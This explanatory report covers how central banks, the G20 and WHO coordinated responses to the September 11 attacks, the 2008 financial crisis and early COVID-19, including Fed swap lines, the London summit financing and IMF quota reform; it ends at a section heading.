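A swap line is an arrangement by which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for that bank's own currency. The European Central Bank used one to draw $5.4 billion from the US Federal Reserve on 12 September 2001, the day NATO's members agreed to invoke Article 5. The Federal Reserve lent far larger sums this way in 2008 and 2020. One morning in 2008, its officials voted on a $330 billion increase in the swap lines less than an hour before they were due to announce it.

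### Why foreign banks run short of dollars

Banks around the world lend and invest in dollars. A German bank that buys American mortgage bonds needs dollars to pay for them, but its depositors mostly hold euros. So it borrows dollars for a few days or weeks at a time and takes out a new loan whenever an old one falls due. Wiggins and Metrick (2015), in *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C*, cite an estimate that by mid-2007 the major European banks had a dollar funding gap of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, which they covered mostly with short-term borrowing.

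If lenders refuse to renew these loans, the bank must sell its dollar assets quickly, often at a loss, or default. Lenders may refuse even a sound bank. In October 2008 Bill Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told colleagues that the lenders had a coordination problem. Each would lend only if it was sure that others would too, according to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*.

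An American bank short of dollars can borrow from the Fed. During the crisis, many foreign banks could not, or they held their collateral at home. Their own central banks can create euros or yen but not dollars, and may have too little foreign currency in reserve. Sheets, Truman and Lowery, who were American officials during the crisis, write in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (2018) that the ECB and the euro area's national central banks held about $200 billion in foreign currency. They add that if many central banks had sold US government bonds at once to raise dollars, they might also have destabilised the bond market.

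The shortage also gave the Fed a domestic reason to lend abroad. European banks rushed to borrow dollars in New York each morning, which pushed up the overnight interest rate that the Fed was trying to hold steady. The rate then fell sharply after the European trading day ended.

### A swap in numbers

Choi, Goldberg and colleagues (2022) describe the steps of a swap. In this invented example, a euro costs $1.25 and the swap lasts 84 days.

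1. The ECB offers dollars to banks in the euro area, which bid for $10 billion and pledge collateral.
2. The ECB asks the Fed for $10 billion, and both confirm the draw.
3. The Fed credits the ECB with $10 billion, and the ECB credits the Fed with €8 billion. The ECB lends the dollars to the banks.
4. After 84 days the banks repay the ECB with interest and get their collateral back.
5. The ECB returns the $10 billion to the Fed with interest and gets back its €8 billion.

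At an annual interest rate of 3%, on a 360-day year, the ECB pays

*$10 billion × 0.03 × 84/360 = $70 million*

The Fed earns this interest and pays none on the euros. In 2008 it typically charged one percentage point more than the expected overnight rate. That was less than private lenders charged during the panic but more than they charged in normal times, so banks had a reason to return to them once the panic passed.

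The two central banks agree at the start on the exchange rate they will use to swap the currencies back. If the euro falls to $1.00 before the swap ends, the Fed's €8 billion is worth only $8 billion, but the ECB still owes $10 billion plus interest. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB also failed to pay. If a borrowing bank fails, the ECB must still repay the Fed in full and recover what it can from the collateral.

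This division of risk saves time because the Fed does not need to examine hundreds of foreign banks that their own central bank already supervises or knows. The Fed also needs little verification, since it holds the other central bank's currency throughout, learns within weeks whether the dollars have come back, and can refuse the next draw.

### Three lines in three days

The Fed had ended its older swap lines with European central banks in 1998 and kept only those with Canada and Mexico. The attacks of September 11 damaged the payment systems in New York, and some European banks with American branches could not get dollars. The Fed's chairman and the president of the New York Fed were both abroad at the time.

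The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US monetary policy and must approve swap lines, met on three consecutive days in September 2001. According to the New Bagehot Project's case study *United States*, it approved $50 billion for the ECB on the 12th, raised Canada's line from $2 billion to $10 billion on the 13th, and approved $30 billion for the Bank of England on the 14th. Only the ECB borrowed, owing $19.5 billion at its peak, and it had repaid everything by Monday the 17th. The new lines expired after 30 days, and Canada's returned to $2 billion.

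The *Dollar-Euro Swap Agreement* (2001) between the New York Fed and the ECB is dated 13 September, the day after the ECB made its first draw. Officials also considered routing dollars through the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but thought this too complicated.

### The slow start in 2007

The next lines took much longer to open. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held American mortgages, and banks became reluctant to lend to one another. The committee approved a $20 billion line for the ECB on 6 December, 119 days later.

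Part of the delay came from the ECB, the prospective borrower. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told the committee that the Fed had believed "for some time" that a swap with the ECB would help, and that the ECB had met that day and expressed interest. Sheets and colleagues explain that the ECB wanted to appear to be helping the Fed with an American problem. Some Fed officials also had doubts. They thought that foreign central banks should use their own reserves first, that help would make them careless, and that new lines might alarm the markets. When the committee approved $4 billion for Switzerland a few days later, William Poole voted against it because the Swiss already had large dollar reserves, according to the Fed's minutes.

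European banks then had to wait for the auctions. The ECB (2007) took the first bids on 17 December and paid out the dollars on the 20th, two weeks after the Fed's approval. The three days it took in 2001 were therefore not typical of new lines. In 2001 the emergency was obvious at once, but in 2007 officials disagreed for months about how serious the shortage was.

### Six weeks after Lehman

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The committee met the next day, and Bernanke asked for authority to open swap lines with no size limit. City A.M.'s *The Federal Reserve has finally released minutes from its 2008 meeting* quotes him as saying he wanted this "so I know I've got my own bazooka here". The members unanimously let a subcommittee of three, including Bernanke, open and enlarge lines without gathering the full committee for every request.

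The totals below follow from amounts that the Federal Reserve (2008) announced at the time and from the account by Sheets and colleagues.

| Date in 2008 | Days since Lehman | Change | Total authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 0 | Lines with the ECB and Switzerland already open | $67 billion |
| 18 September | 3 | Japan, Britain and Canada added | $247 billion |
| 24 September | 9 | Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark added | $277 billion |
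| 26 September | 11 | ECB and Swiss lines enlarged | $290 billion |
| 29 September | 14 | All nine lines enlarged | $620 billion |
| 13–14 October | 28–29 | Limits removed for the ECB, Switzerland, Britain and Japan | No overall limit |
| 28–29 October | 43–44 | New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore added | No overall limit |

The Federal Reserve's *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* shows how the largest increase in the swap lines was approved. The call began at 9 a.m., with an announcement planned for 10. Bernanke already had the authority to act but wanted a vote because the sum was so large. Dudley reported that the other central banks had asked for bigger lines "with some encouragement on our part" and that only Japan's confirmation was still missing. After a few questions about possible losses, all ten voters said yes. Bernanke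 noted that the three officials briefing the committee had worked all night, one of them on the rescue of an American bank. The one-hour timetable was possible because staff had already settled the terms with nine central banks.

The law also made this speed possible. Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act gives the Fed standing authority for such swaps, so it needed neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress. By contrast, Sheets and colleagues say that a proposal for the Fed to lend dollars through the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, would have required explicit authorisation from Congress.

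Congress still affected how much the Fed could lend. When the Fed lends new dollars, the overnight interest rate tends to fall below its target. In September the US Treasury offset this by selling extra bonds and leaving the proceeds at the Fed, but the legal limit on government debt restricted these sales. In early October Congress allowed the Fed to pay interest on the money banks keep with it, which helped support the overnight rate. The Fed began paying it on 9 October and removed the first limits on swaps four days later.

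Foreign central banks owed the Fed $62 billion in mid-September, $500 billion by the end of October and $583 billion at the peak in December. The ECB owed more than $310 billion of the peak amount, well above its reserves. Choi and colleagues put the peak at $598 billion. Wiggins and Metrick report total lending of $10 trillion, but this figure must count the same money again each time a central bank renewed a swap.

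### The joint rate cut of 8 October

Central banks took longer to act together on interest rates. On 8 October, 23 days after Lehman failed, the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced rate cuts in a joint statement, and the Bank of Japan expressed strong support, according to the Federal Reserve (2008). The Fed lowered its target rate from 2% to 1.5%.

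The ECB had raised its interest rate in July because it was worried about inflation. PBS (2008) reported that the bank was still reluctant to lower the rate only a week before the joint cut. A rate cut changes borrowing costs throughout a central bank's economy, whereas a swap line gives its banks dollars without changing domestic policy. That probably explains why the ECB accepted larger swap lines first.

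China's central bank also cut rates that day, but it may have decided to do so separately, because the joint statement did not list China among the participants. Inman (2008), a property news service, nevertheless described the banks as acting together.

### The choice of four emerging economies

During international meetings in October 2008, the governor of Mexico's central bank, Guillermo Ortiz, asked the Fed for a swap line. Brazil, South Korea and Singapore also wanted one. On 28 October the Fed's staff proposed a line of $30 billion for each of the four countries. Nathan Sheets, who presented the plan, said that a country had to be large enough to matter to the world economy, its policies had to be sound, and the line had to be likely to help.

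These lines came with more conditions than those for richer countries. Each draw was limited to $5 billion and needed the subcommittee's approval, and the borrower had to announce it publicly. If a central bank did not repay, the Fed could seize that bank's other assets at the New York Fed.

The choice of countries was partly political. The staff consulted the Treasury and the State Department, and Bernanke spoke to both secretaries. He reported that both agreed these were the right four countries and that the Fed "probably shouldn't do more". Charles Plosser, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, was uneasy about asking the State Department which countries could have a line.

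Other members suggested lending against US government bonds instead, so that the Fed would not have to choose between countries. Bernanke replied that this would mean renegotiating everything, and he hoped to announce the lines the next day alongside a new IMF lending programme. The committee unanimously approved the lines as negotiated.

Sheets told the committee that a week earlier he would have said there was no way the IMF could move so quickly on its programme. No country borrowed from it. Sheets and colleagues attribute this to the programme's conditions, though they were light, and to the stigma of going to the IMF. Of the four new swap lines, only South Korea's was used much, peaking at just over $16 billion.

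### Standing lines and March 2020

The Fed closed all these lines on 1 February 2010. When a debt crisis hit the euro area that May, it reopened five of them, with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. In October 2013 the six central banks made the arrangement permanent, with no fixed limit on the amounts. Any of them can also borrow the others' currencies.

In March 2020 the pandemic caused another rush for dollars. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. The Federal Reserve's policy committee met by video four days later, on Sunday 15 March, according to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2020). That day the six central banks cut the charge for borrowing dollars from 0.5 to 0.25 percentage points above the expected overnight rate. They also added 84-day loans to the weekly offer of seven-day loans.

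On 19 March the Fed reopened temporary lines of up to $30 billion or $60 billion each with the nine other central banks that had received lines in 2008. On the 20th the six banks with standing lines moved their auctions of seven-day loans from weekly to daily. Borrowing rose from almost nothing before the pandemic to $160 billion by the 19th, according to *The Fed's Dollar Liquidity Swap Lines* (Wells 2024). It peaked at $449 billion in late May.

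Comparing 2020 with 2008 gives a rough measure of how much time the standing lines saved. After Lehman failed, the Fed took 28 days to remove the limits on its lines with the ECB, Britain and Switzerland, and a day longer for Japan. In 2020 the standing lines had no limits, so the central banks only had to change the price and the auction schedule. But the Fed also restored the nine temporary lines, which had long expired, just four days after easing the terms of the standing ones. Much of the gain in speed may therefore have come from having used the same design with the same partners before.

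Permanent lines do not help officials recognise a crisis sooner. The committee held five emergency meetings in March 2020. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) reports that five weeks before the first of these, one governor said some people were treating the virus like the "Andromeda Strain", the deadly microbe in a science fiction novel.

On 31 March the Fed added a facility for central banks without swap lines. Foreign monetary authorities can exchange US government bonds they keep at the New York Fed for dollars overnight, then buy them back the next day or renew the loan. Foreign official holders had cut their holdings of these bonds by nearly $150 billion in March, which strained the market. The design resembles the one Bernanke had set aside in 2008 for lack of time. The Fed made the facility permanent in July 2021.

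### Whether the lines lowered the cost of dollars

Economists measure the dollar shortage by how much more banks pay to get dollars by exchanging another currency than by borrowing them directly. Several studies of 2007 and 2008 compared this premium for currencies with and without swap lines and found that the lines reduced it. A 2010 study by Allen and Moessner, cited by Sheets and colleagues, found that money-market premiums fell substantially only after the unlimited lines of 13 October 2008, which suggests the earlier lines were too small. However, the US government announced guarantees for bank debt and put capital into large banks at almost the same time, so the swap lines may not explain the whole fall.

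South Korea provides a cleaner test within a single country, because its central bank lent dollars to banks both from its own reserves and from the Fed's line. Baba and Shim found in 2011 that loans funded by the Fed eased the shortage, while those from reserves did not. They suggest that the Fed's dollars added to what South Korea could spend in a crisis, while lending from reserves reduced it. However, the two kinds of loan may have been made under different market conditions.

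The first of two studies of 2020 that Choi and colleagues describe compared the premium on the days around each announcement with its average over the two days before. The move to daily auctions slowed the premium's rise for currencies with standing lines, and the premium on one-week borrowing improved when the dollars from those auctions arrived. The three-month premium did not improve immediately, apparently because banks built up their own cash before lending to others for longer periods.

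The second study followed 21 currencies from January to June. The premium rose for all of them in late March, but significantly less for those with swap lines. After the Fed opened its bond facility, the premium fell more for the currencies without lines. This is weak evidence that the facility helped, because hardly anyone used it. All the premiums also returned to about their earlier level, so those that had risen most fell most. The smaller rise for countries with swap lines is stronger evidence that the lines helped, although the Fed had chosen those countries partly because they were financially sound.

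### Who cannot count on a line

In 2008 the Fed refused Iceland's request for a swap line of $1 billion to $2 billion. Iceland's banks owed about $170 billion, and Sheets argued that a line that small could not restore confidence in them. Chile, Indonesia, Peru and the Dominican Republic also asked without success. When members asked, Sheets said the staff had done everything possible to discourage further requests. Wells quotes a governor of India's central bank who called his country's exclusion "virtual apartheid".

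Neither China nor Russia was among the fourteen central banks that received swap lines from the Fed in 2008 and 2020. China has built its own network of lines to 41 countries, with a combined limit of more than $550 billion, but these supply renminbi. The Fed's bond facility is open to many more central banks than its swap lines, but each must apply to the Fed, which can refuse them and screens their transactions for compliance with sanctions.

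Even a partner with a standing line depends on decisions in Washington. In 2008 the Fed kept the right to approve each draw even after it removed the limits, and criticism in Congress grew as the loans did. A future committee could come under pressure to withhold dollars from a government in dispute with the United States. The best reason to expect the Fed to keep lending is the one its officials gave at the time, that a dollar shortage abroad soon raises borrowing costs and forces bond sales in the United States, so refusing an important partner would hurt Americans too. That argument is strong for the euro area or Japan but much weaker for a country the size of Iceland.

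## Raising the G20 to a leaders' summit in 2008 and 2009

The Federal Reserve removed the limits on its largest swap lines 28 days after Lehman Brothers failed. The leaders of the Group of Twenty (G20) first met 61 days after the failure and announced their largest measures after 199 days. They still moved quickly for heads of government, and they saved time by taking over a forum that their finance ministers had used for nine years.

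The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a yearly meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors from 19 countries and the European Union. Its members include China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States and the large European economies. Their leaders had never met as a group before 2008. Until then, the main economic summit for leaders was the Group of Eight (G8), a group of seven rich democracies and Russia. The finance ministers of the seven democracies also met without Russia, as the G7.

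The dates below come mainly from *Plans for the First G20 Leaders Meeting* (Guebert 2008) and *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (Truman 2019).

| Date | Days since Lehman | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2008 | 8 | French president Nicolas Sarkozy proposes a summit at the UN |
| 10–11 October | 25–26 | G7 and then G20 finance ministers meet |
| 18 October | 33 | President Bush announces a summit at Camp David |
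| 22 October | 37 | The United States invites the G20 leaders |
| 8–9 November | 54–55 | G20 finance ministers meet in São Paulo |
| 14–15 November | 60–61 | Washington summit |
| 14 March 2009 | 180 | G20 finance ministers meet in Horsham, England |
| 1–2 April | 198–199 | London summit |

American politics probably explains some of the delay. Bush had decided that the leaders would not meet until after the presidential election of 4 November. European governments wanted the second summit within 100 days of the first, which would have meant late February. The leaders instead agreed to meet by 30 April, 100 days after the new president, Barack Obama, took office.

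### Choosing who would attend

At Camp David, Sarkozy asked Bush to invite the G8 and a few other countries to New York, where he said the crisis had started. Sarkozy wanted to leave out finance officials because he blamed them for the crisis. The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, offered the UN's headquarters for a G8 summit. Sarkozy and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, had been pressing for a wider overhaul of financial regulation. Bush announced the summit that day. According to The Washington Times (2008), he gave no date, place or list of members and said only that developed and developing nations would attend.

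Australia's prime minister, Kevin Rudd, had already phoned Bush on 10 October to urge him to include the big Asian countries. The Irish Times' *Rudd accused of Bush 'fool' comments* says an Australian newspaper reported that Bush replied, "What's the G20?", but the White House rejected this account. The Conversation's *FactCheck* credits Rudd with lobbying hard for a G20 summit, but notes that former Canadian prime minister Paul Martin had promoted the idea for years.

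In his *Remarks at the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008), Bush said his first decision was whom to invite, and that he chose the G20 over the G8 or a "G-13". Governments had long accepted that an enlarged G8 should include China, India and Brazil, but they disagreed about which other countries to add. Choosing the G20 allowed Bush to avoid that argument. The G20 also covered a wider range of regions and income levels, and its finance ministers and their deputies already worked together. A Canadian press report collected in Guebert's *G20 Economic Summit* (2008) described the invitation as a sharp change of attitude, because the Americans had resisted a broader group.

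Spain's campaign for a seat suggests how long an argument over membership might have taken. Spain belonged to neither the G8 nor the G20. Its prime minister, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, lobbied for an invitation, King Juan Carlos pointed to the size of Spain's economy, and Argentina's president supported the bid. Sarkozy finally offered Zapatero a seat that France held because it was chairing the European Council. Spain and the Netherlands attended as part of the French delegation, according to the G20 Research Group's *Plans for the London G20 Summit 2009*. Poland and Venezuela also asked to come. Seven African heads of state appointed Denis Sassou Nguesso, president of the Republic of the Congo, to represent them, although he had no invitation.

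None of this delayed the summit, because the invitations had already gone out. If Bush had drawn up a new list, he would have had to deal with many such claims before inviting anyone, and each country he added would have strengthened the case of the next. The existing list was no fairer, as the African leaders pointed out, but it gave him a ready answer to every request. The G20 leaders used it again in London to decide who should join the Financial Stability Forum, a body of financial regulators. They admitted every G20 member, plus Spain and the European Commission, because choosing among the G20 members could have held up the meeting.

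The G20 also already had officials who could prepare a text. Finance deputies worked on it with the leaders' personal representatives, and the finance ministers discussed many of the same topics in São Paulo a week before the summit. The G20 Research Group's *Agenda for the G20 Leaders Summit* (2008) scheduled a dinner on Friday and a plenary session from 9:20 on Saturday morning. Bush was announcing the results by 2:11 that afternoon. The leaders could hardly have negotiated a five-page declaration and a 47-point action plan in under five hours, so officials must have settled most of the text beforehand.

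Bush noted that the Washington summit had taken three weeks to prepare, while the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which designed the IMF and the World Bank, had taken two years. The comparison overstates the G20's speed, since the summit founded no institution. But it fits the historical pattern Eichengreen describes in *International Policy Coordination*, in which established procedures and precedents make agreement easier to reach. A standing forum saves time only if governments use it. In March 2020, Truman complained in *The G-20 must wake up to the COVID-19 crisis* that the group had been an afterthought in the pandemic.

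### What the Washington summit added

The most urgent rescue measures were in place before the leaders met. On 10 October the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors promised to use all available tools to prevent the failure of important banks. Their meeting had begun with Europeans blaming the United States, according to Truman, but within four days most of their governments had acted. On 12 October euro area leaders, who had failed to agree on a common approach on 4 October, adopted one modelled on Britain's. The next day Britain put capital into two large banking groups, and American officials persuaded the heads of nine large banks to accept government capital.

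The G7 could act quickly because each government was rescuing its own banks with its own money. Britain had announced its programme two days before the meeting, and the US Congress had approved $700 billion on 3 October. The ministers only had to agree on the general approach.

Much of the Washington declaration endorsed work that governments had already begun, including economic stimulus, support for banks and a review of financial regulation. The leaders set no common target for spending or tax cuts. The declaration called for fiscal measures "as appropriate", which left the choice to each government. In the G20 Research Group's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (2008), an American official explained that many countries had acted in the previous two weeks and that each was at a different stage of the slowdown.

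The action plan was more specific about regulation. For example, it gave regulators until 31 March 2009 to require firms to disclose more about complex financial products. These measures were meant mainly to prevent another crisis, so their slower timetable did little harm.

The leaders also promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months, even ones that world trade rules allowed. This pledge could take effect immediately because governments only had to refrain from adding barriers. But most members soon broke it. Drezner counts 47 restrictive measures by 17 of the 20 members within about six months.

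Truman nevertheless considers the pledge a success, because governments imposed far fewer restrictions than expected from past recessions. He cites a 2013 study in which Chad Bown and Meredith Crowley credit the pledge and the close monitoring of trade measures by international bodies and researchers. The two assessments are compatible, since a government may break a promise in small ways and still avoid a trade war. However, the pledge's effect is hard to separate from that of existing trade agreements, which already exposed governments to retaliation.

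### How much of the $1.1 trillion was new

Guebert's *The G20 London Summit Commitments* counts 88 commitments from the London summit. The financing for the world economy, which made the headlines, totaled $1.1 trillion and had four main parts.

| Part | Amount announced | What the figure included |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to the IMF | $500 billion | $200 billion that Japan and EU members had already promised |
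| New IMF reserve assets | $250 billion | A new allocation to all IMF members |
| Trade finance | $250 billion | Short-term credit over two years, with renewed loans counted again |
| Lending by development banks | $100 billion | Additional loans over two years |

Critics soon disputed the total. Amandla's *G20 "trillion" dollar magic trick* estimated that less than half of it was new or guaranteed. Only about half of the $500 billion for the IMF was firmly committed, and most of that had been announced before the summit.

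The $250 billion figure for trade finance was also inflated. Truman explains that it was based on lending the same money repeatedly over two years, for 90 days at a time. If the whole figure was calculated this way, about $31 billion in outstanding loans would have been enough to reach it.

The other two parts were more substantial. Lending by the development banks later rose by more than the leaders had promised. The new reserve assets, called special drawing rights, were the clearest addition. The IMF creates these and distributes them to its members, which can exchange them for dollars or other major currencies.

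Truman has a personal interest in this episode because he had proposed the $250 billion allocation himself, in the *Financial Times* on 5 March 2009. Officials in several governments and at the IMF objected that it would give countries money without conditions and might cause inflation. Brown took up the idea once US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had signalled his support, and lobbied other European leaders. On the night before the agreement, those leaders' officials said that they personally disliked the plan but had orders to accept it. A leaders' summit can save time because a president or prime minister can overrule a reluctant ministry.

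American law determined the size of the allocation. The US government could support it without asking Congress as long as the American share was no larger than the country's IMF quota, the amount it subscribes to the fund, and a total of $250 billion stayed within that limit. The allocation took effect on 28 August, 148 days after the summit and sooner than most of the other London proposals.

A dispute between France and China nearly prevented the agreement. France wanted action against tax havens, which China took as criticism of Macau, a Chinese territory with an offshore financial centre. Officials found compromise wording.

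The London summit probably did not turn the crisis around. Share prices had reached their lowest point in early March, almost a month before the summit, and world trade had begun a slow recovery after January. Investors may have anticipated the summit's results, and the extra money for the IMF probably reassured countries that might need a loan. But American authorities were also buying bonds and preparing to test the strength of their largest banks, so the summit's own effect is hard to measure.

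### Coordinated stimulus or parallel action

In London the leaders also said they were undertaking a "concerted fiscal expansion" worth $5 trillion by the end of 2010. The IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had called the previous December for a stimulus of 2% of world output. American officials supported him, but governments could not agree on what to count as stimulus. According to Brookings' *The April 2009 London G-20 Summit in Retrospect*, the United States and Britain wanted to count only new decisions to spend more or cut taxes. Continental Europeans also wanted to count automatic stabilisers, meaning the fall in tax receipts and rise in unemployment benefits that occur in any recession.

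Brookings names the G20's planned $5 trillion fiscal expansion, together with low interest rates, as the main reason the recession ended. But *The Economic and Political Case for Coordinating Fiscal Stimulus* (Triggs, 2018) attributes only 34% of that total to deliberate stimulus. Automatic stabilisers made up 36%, and spending unrelated to the crisis, mostly on defence, made up the other 30%. About two thirds of the total therefore needed no coordination.

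Truman and Triggs use figures for different periods, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about whether governments kept the promise. Truman cites an IMF estimate of $2.7 trillion for 2009 alone, while Triggs puts the expansion delivered from 2008 to 2010 at $6.38 trillion.

It is harder to establish whether the G20 caused any of the deliberate stimulus. The political economist Eric Helleiner points out that China announced its large package before the Washington summit. In *The G20 didn't help much during the financial crisis* (Good Authority, 2015), he says that people have often exaggerated the G20's role in managing the crisis, and that the Fed's swap lines mattered more. Raghuram Rajan, later the governor of India's central bank, wrote that the leaders were "pushing on an open door".

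Triggs replies that governments adopted more than one stimulus package over several years, and that ministers and officials discussed stimulus throughout. To find out whether those discussions affected policy, he interviewed 61 leaders, ministers, central bankers and officials from every G20 member. Representatives of 11 of the 20 economies said their governments had provided more stimulus because of the G20, in some cases by as much as half a percent of national output. The share was 70% among the smaller economies and 40% among the larger ones.

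Participants described two ways the forum had influenced them. Rudd said he could tell Australian voters that the rest of the world was doing the same. Martin Parkinson, a senior Australian official, said that by talking to one another, leaders understood the danger and their effects on each other better than they would have at home. A former American official was less impressed and spoke of a "coincidence of interest".

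These interviews are the best evidence that the G20 had some effect, but the interviewees probably overstated it. Triggs conducted the interviews in 2017, and people who had spent years attending G20 meetings had a motive to believe the meetings mattered. They also had to guess what their governments would have done without the G20. Still, their testimony is more credible because officials from large countries often denied any influence, while those from smaller countries, which gain more from their neighbours' spending, reported the most.

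Triggs also used an economic model to estimate what each country gained when governments raised spending by 1% of national output. Australia's output in the first year rose by 0.54% if every member spent more, by 0.26% if only Australia did, and by 0.22% if only the others did. On average, countries gained twice as much by acting together as by acting alone. But in the model every country did better by spending more, whatever the others did.

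These incentives are the opposite of those in Gan's example of two countries that have paused AI development, where each gains by breaking the pause. G20 members did not need to inspect one another's budgets before acting, because a government that held back would mainly hurt its own economy. By Keohane's definition, the decision to stimulate was closer to harmony than to cooperation. The G20 probably had more effect on the size of some packages, especially in smaller countries, than on whether governments acted.

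### The year lost to disagreement about the crisis

Truman considers the coordination of late 2008 and early 2009 a success but thinks it came far too late. BNP Paribas froze three funds in August 2007, 403 days before Lehman failed and 602 days before the London summit. Two thirds of the time between that first alarm and the summit had therefore passed before leaders began to discuss a meeting.

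He attributes the delay to the lack of a shared diagnosis, which gave governments little reason to negotiate a joint solution. European officials regarded the crisis as an American problem caused by poor regulation, and central bankers thought banks were only short of ready cash. In October 2007 the G7 ministers publicly expressed confidence in the economy, while some of them discussed the risks more openly in private. In June 2008 the Bank for International Settlements still recommended higher interest rates to fight inflation.

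Truman argues that they could have used those thirteen months to cut interest rates together, extend the swap lines to more countries and agree on how to handle the failure of an international bank. He thinks they accepted the need for joint action only once it was obvious.

Truman's argument benefits from hindsight. In April 2007 he himself put the chance of a hard landing for the world economy at only 10%, even if fear took hold in the markets. Officials also had reason to sound calm in public, since a warning from a central bank can start the panic it describes. Truman concedes that nobody knows how worried the people who wrote the reassuring reports really were.

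The American officials in charge offered a different defence in their memoirs, writing that they were very worried before Lehman failed but had few legal means to stop a collapse. Ben Bernanke, Geithner and Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, recall asking a senior congressman, Barney Frank, for new powers to deal with failing financial firms and being told that the politics would be impossible. These legal and political limits explain why the United States did not do more at home, but not why the European Central Bank raised interest rates in July 2008. A shared diagnosis would probably have helped most with measures that needed no new law, such as interest rates and swap lines.

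### IMF quota reform, promised in 2008 and in force in 2016

The leaders in Washington promised to give emerging and developing countries a greater say in the IMF. A member's quota largely determines both its subscription and its votes, so keeping this promise meant redistributing voting power among governments. In London the leaders asked the IMF to complete a review of quotas by January 2011.

They did not make the emergency money depend on this review. Geithner proposed expanding an existing arrangement for borrowing from members because a quota increase could have taken years to negotiate and carry out. The IMF therefore had more to lend while its members were still arguing about votes.

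The negotiations over IMF reform finished on schedule, and the G20 endorsed the reforms in late 2010, about two years after the Washington summit. The United States had enough votes to block them, and its government needed approval from Congress to accept them. Congress did not give that approval until December 2015, and the reforms took effect in 2016, more than five years after the G20 endorsed them.

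The special drawing rights had also needed American support, but the Treasury could give it without Congress, and they took effect in under five months. The quota reform was more contentious because some countries had to lose influence for others to gain it. That can explain the two years of negotiation, but not the five years that followed, after governments had agreed on the terms.

The delay did not stop the IMF from lending during the crisis, but it damaged the IMF's standing. *Legacies of the 2008 Crisis for Global Financial Governance* (Helleiner, 2016) lists it among the reasons emerging economies looked for alternatives. In July 2014, while the reform still needed approval from Congress, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa created a $100 billion fund to lend to one another in a crisis.

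## International cooperation in the COVID-19 pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, learned of an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. It alerted every government within five days. In 2001 the UN Security Council had passed its first resolution on the September 11 attacks in little more than a day, but it did not pass one on the pandemic until 1 July 2020. In the meantime, central banks reopened their swap lines within days, while governments competed for masks and vaccines.

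Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19* (2021), The Independent Panel's review of the international response. WHO's member states requested the review in May 2020.

| Date | Days since 31 December 2019 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2020 | 5 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | 11 | The genome of the virus becomes public |
| 30 January | 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |
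| 16 March | 76 | G7 leaders meet by video |
| 26 March | 86 | G20 leaders meet by video |
| 15 April | 106 | G20 governments agree to suspend poor countries' debt payments |
| April | about 110 | WHO and its partners launch COVAX to share vaccines |
| 1 July | 183 | The Security Council supports a global ceasefire |
| February 2021 | about 410 | COVAX delivers its first vaccines |

### How the alarm works

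The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement on outbreaks among nearly all the world's states. Governments had been revising them for about a decade when the SARS epidemic of 2003 pushed them to finish, and the version that applied in 2020 came into force in 2007. An alert goes through five steps:

1. National officials assess an urgent outbreak within 48 hours.
2. If it might become an international emergency, they notify WHO within another 24 hours.
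3. If WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it asks the government to verify the report, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.
4. WHO's director-general convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, to which the affected government may present its views.
5. The director-general considers the committee's advice and decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern".

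A government must notify WHO of an outbreak that meets two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. The risk of restrictions also gives a government a reason not to report the outbreak, because they can be expensive for its country.

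If officials meet the deadlines in the International Health Regulations, WHO learns of an outbreak within three days of national authorities hearing about it. The regulations set no deadline for declaring a public health emergency of international concern, and the recommendations that accompany a declaration are not binding.

### Thirty days to an emergency declaration

WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak by three routes on the same day, and none of them was a formal notification from China. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO after seeing press reports. ProMED, a website that monitors outbreaks, posted a machine translation of a Chinese news story. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for more information on 1 January, and two days later Chinese officials gave it initial details of 44 cases.

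For most of January, governments lacked proof that the virus was spreading from person to person. There were signs of this by the end of December, but Chinese experts confirmed it only on 20 January. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. It met again a week later, after the director-general had visited China, and recommended the declaration. By then there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

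The Independent Panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, so the committee's disagreement delayed the declaration by eight days. The panel also thought WHO could have told governments much earlier to assume that the virus was spreading between people, as respiratory viruses usually do. It blamed the regulations more than the officials, because they require WHO to verify reports and keep them confidential while a virus spreads.

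WHO's director-general chose the two chairs of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, and its members included Zhong Nanshan, a senior Chinese medical adviser, so the panel was not entirely independent of the people it assessed. This may have softened its account of January 2020, in which it called WHO's early alerts "rapid and assiduous". But the dates it reports still show where the delays occurred, and missing information explains that month's delays better than rivalry or scarcity does.

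### The lost month of February

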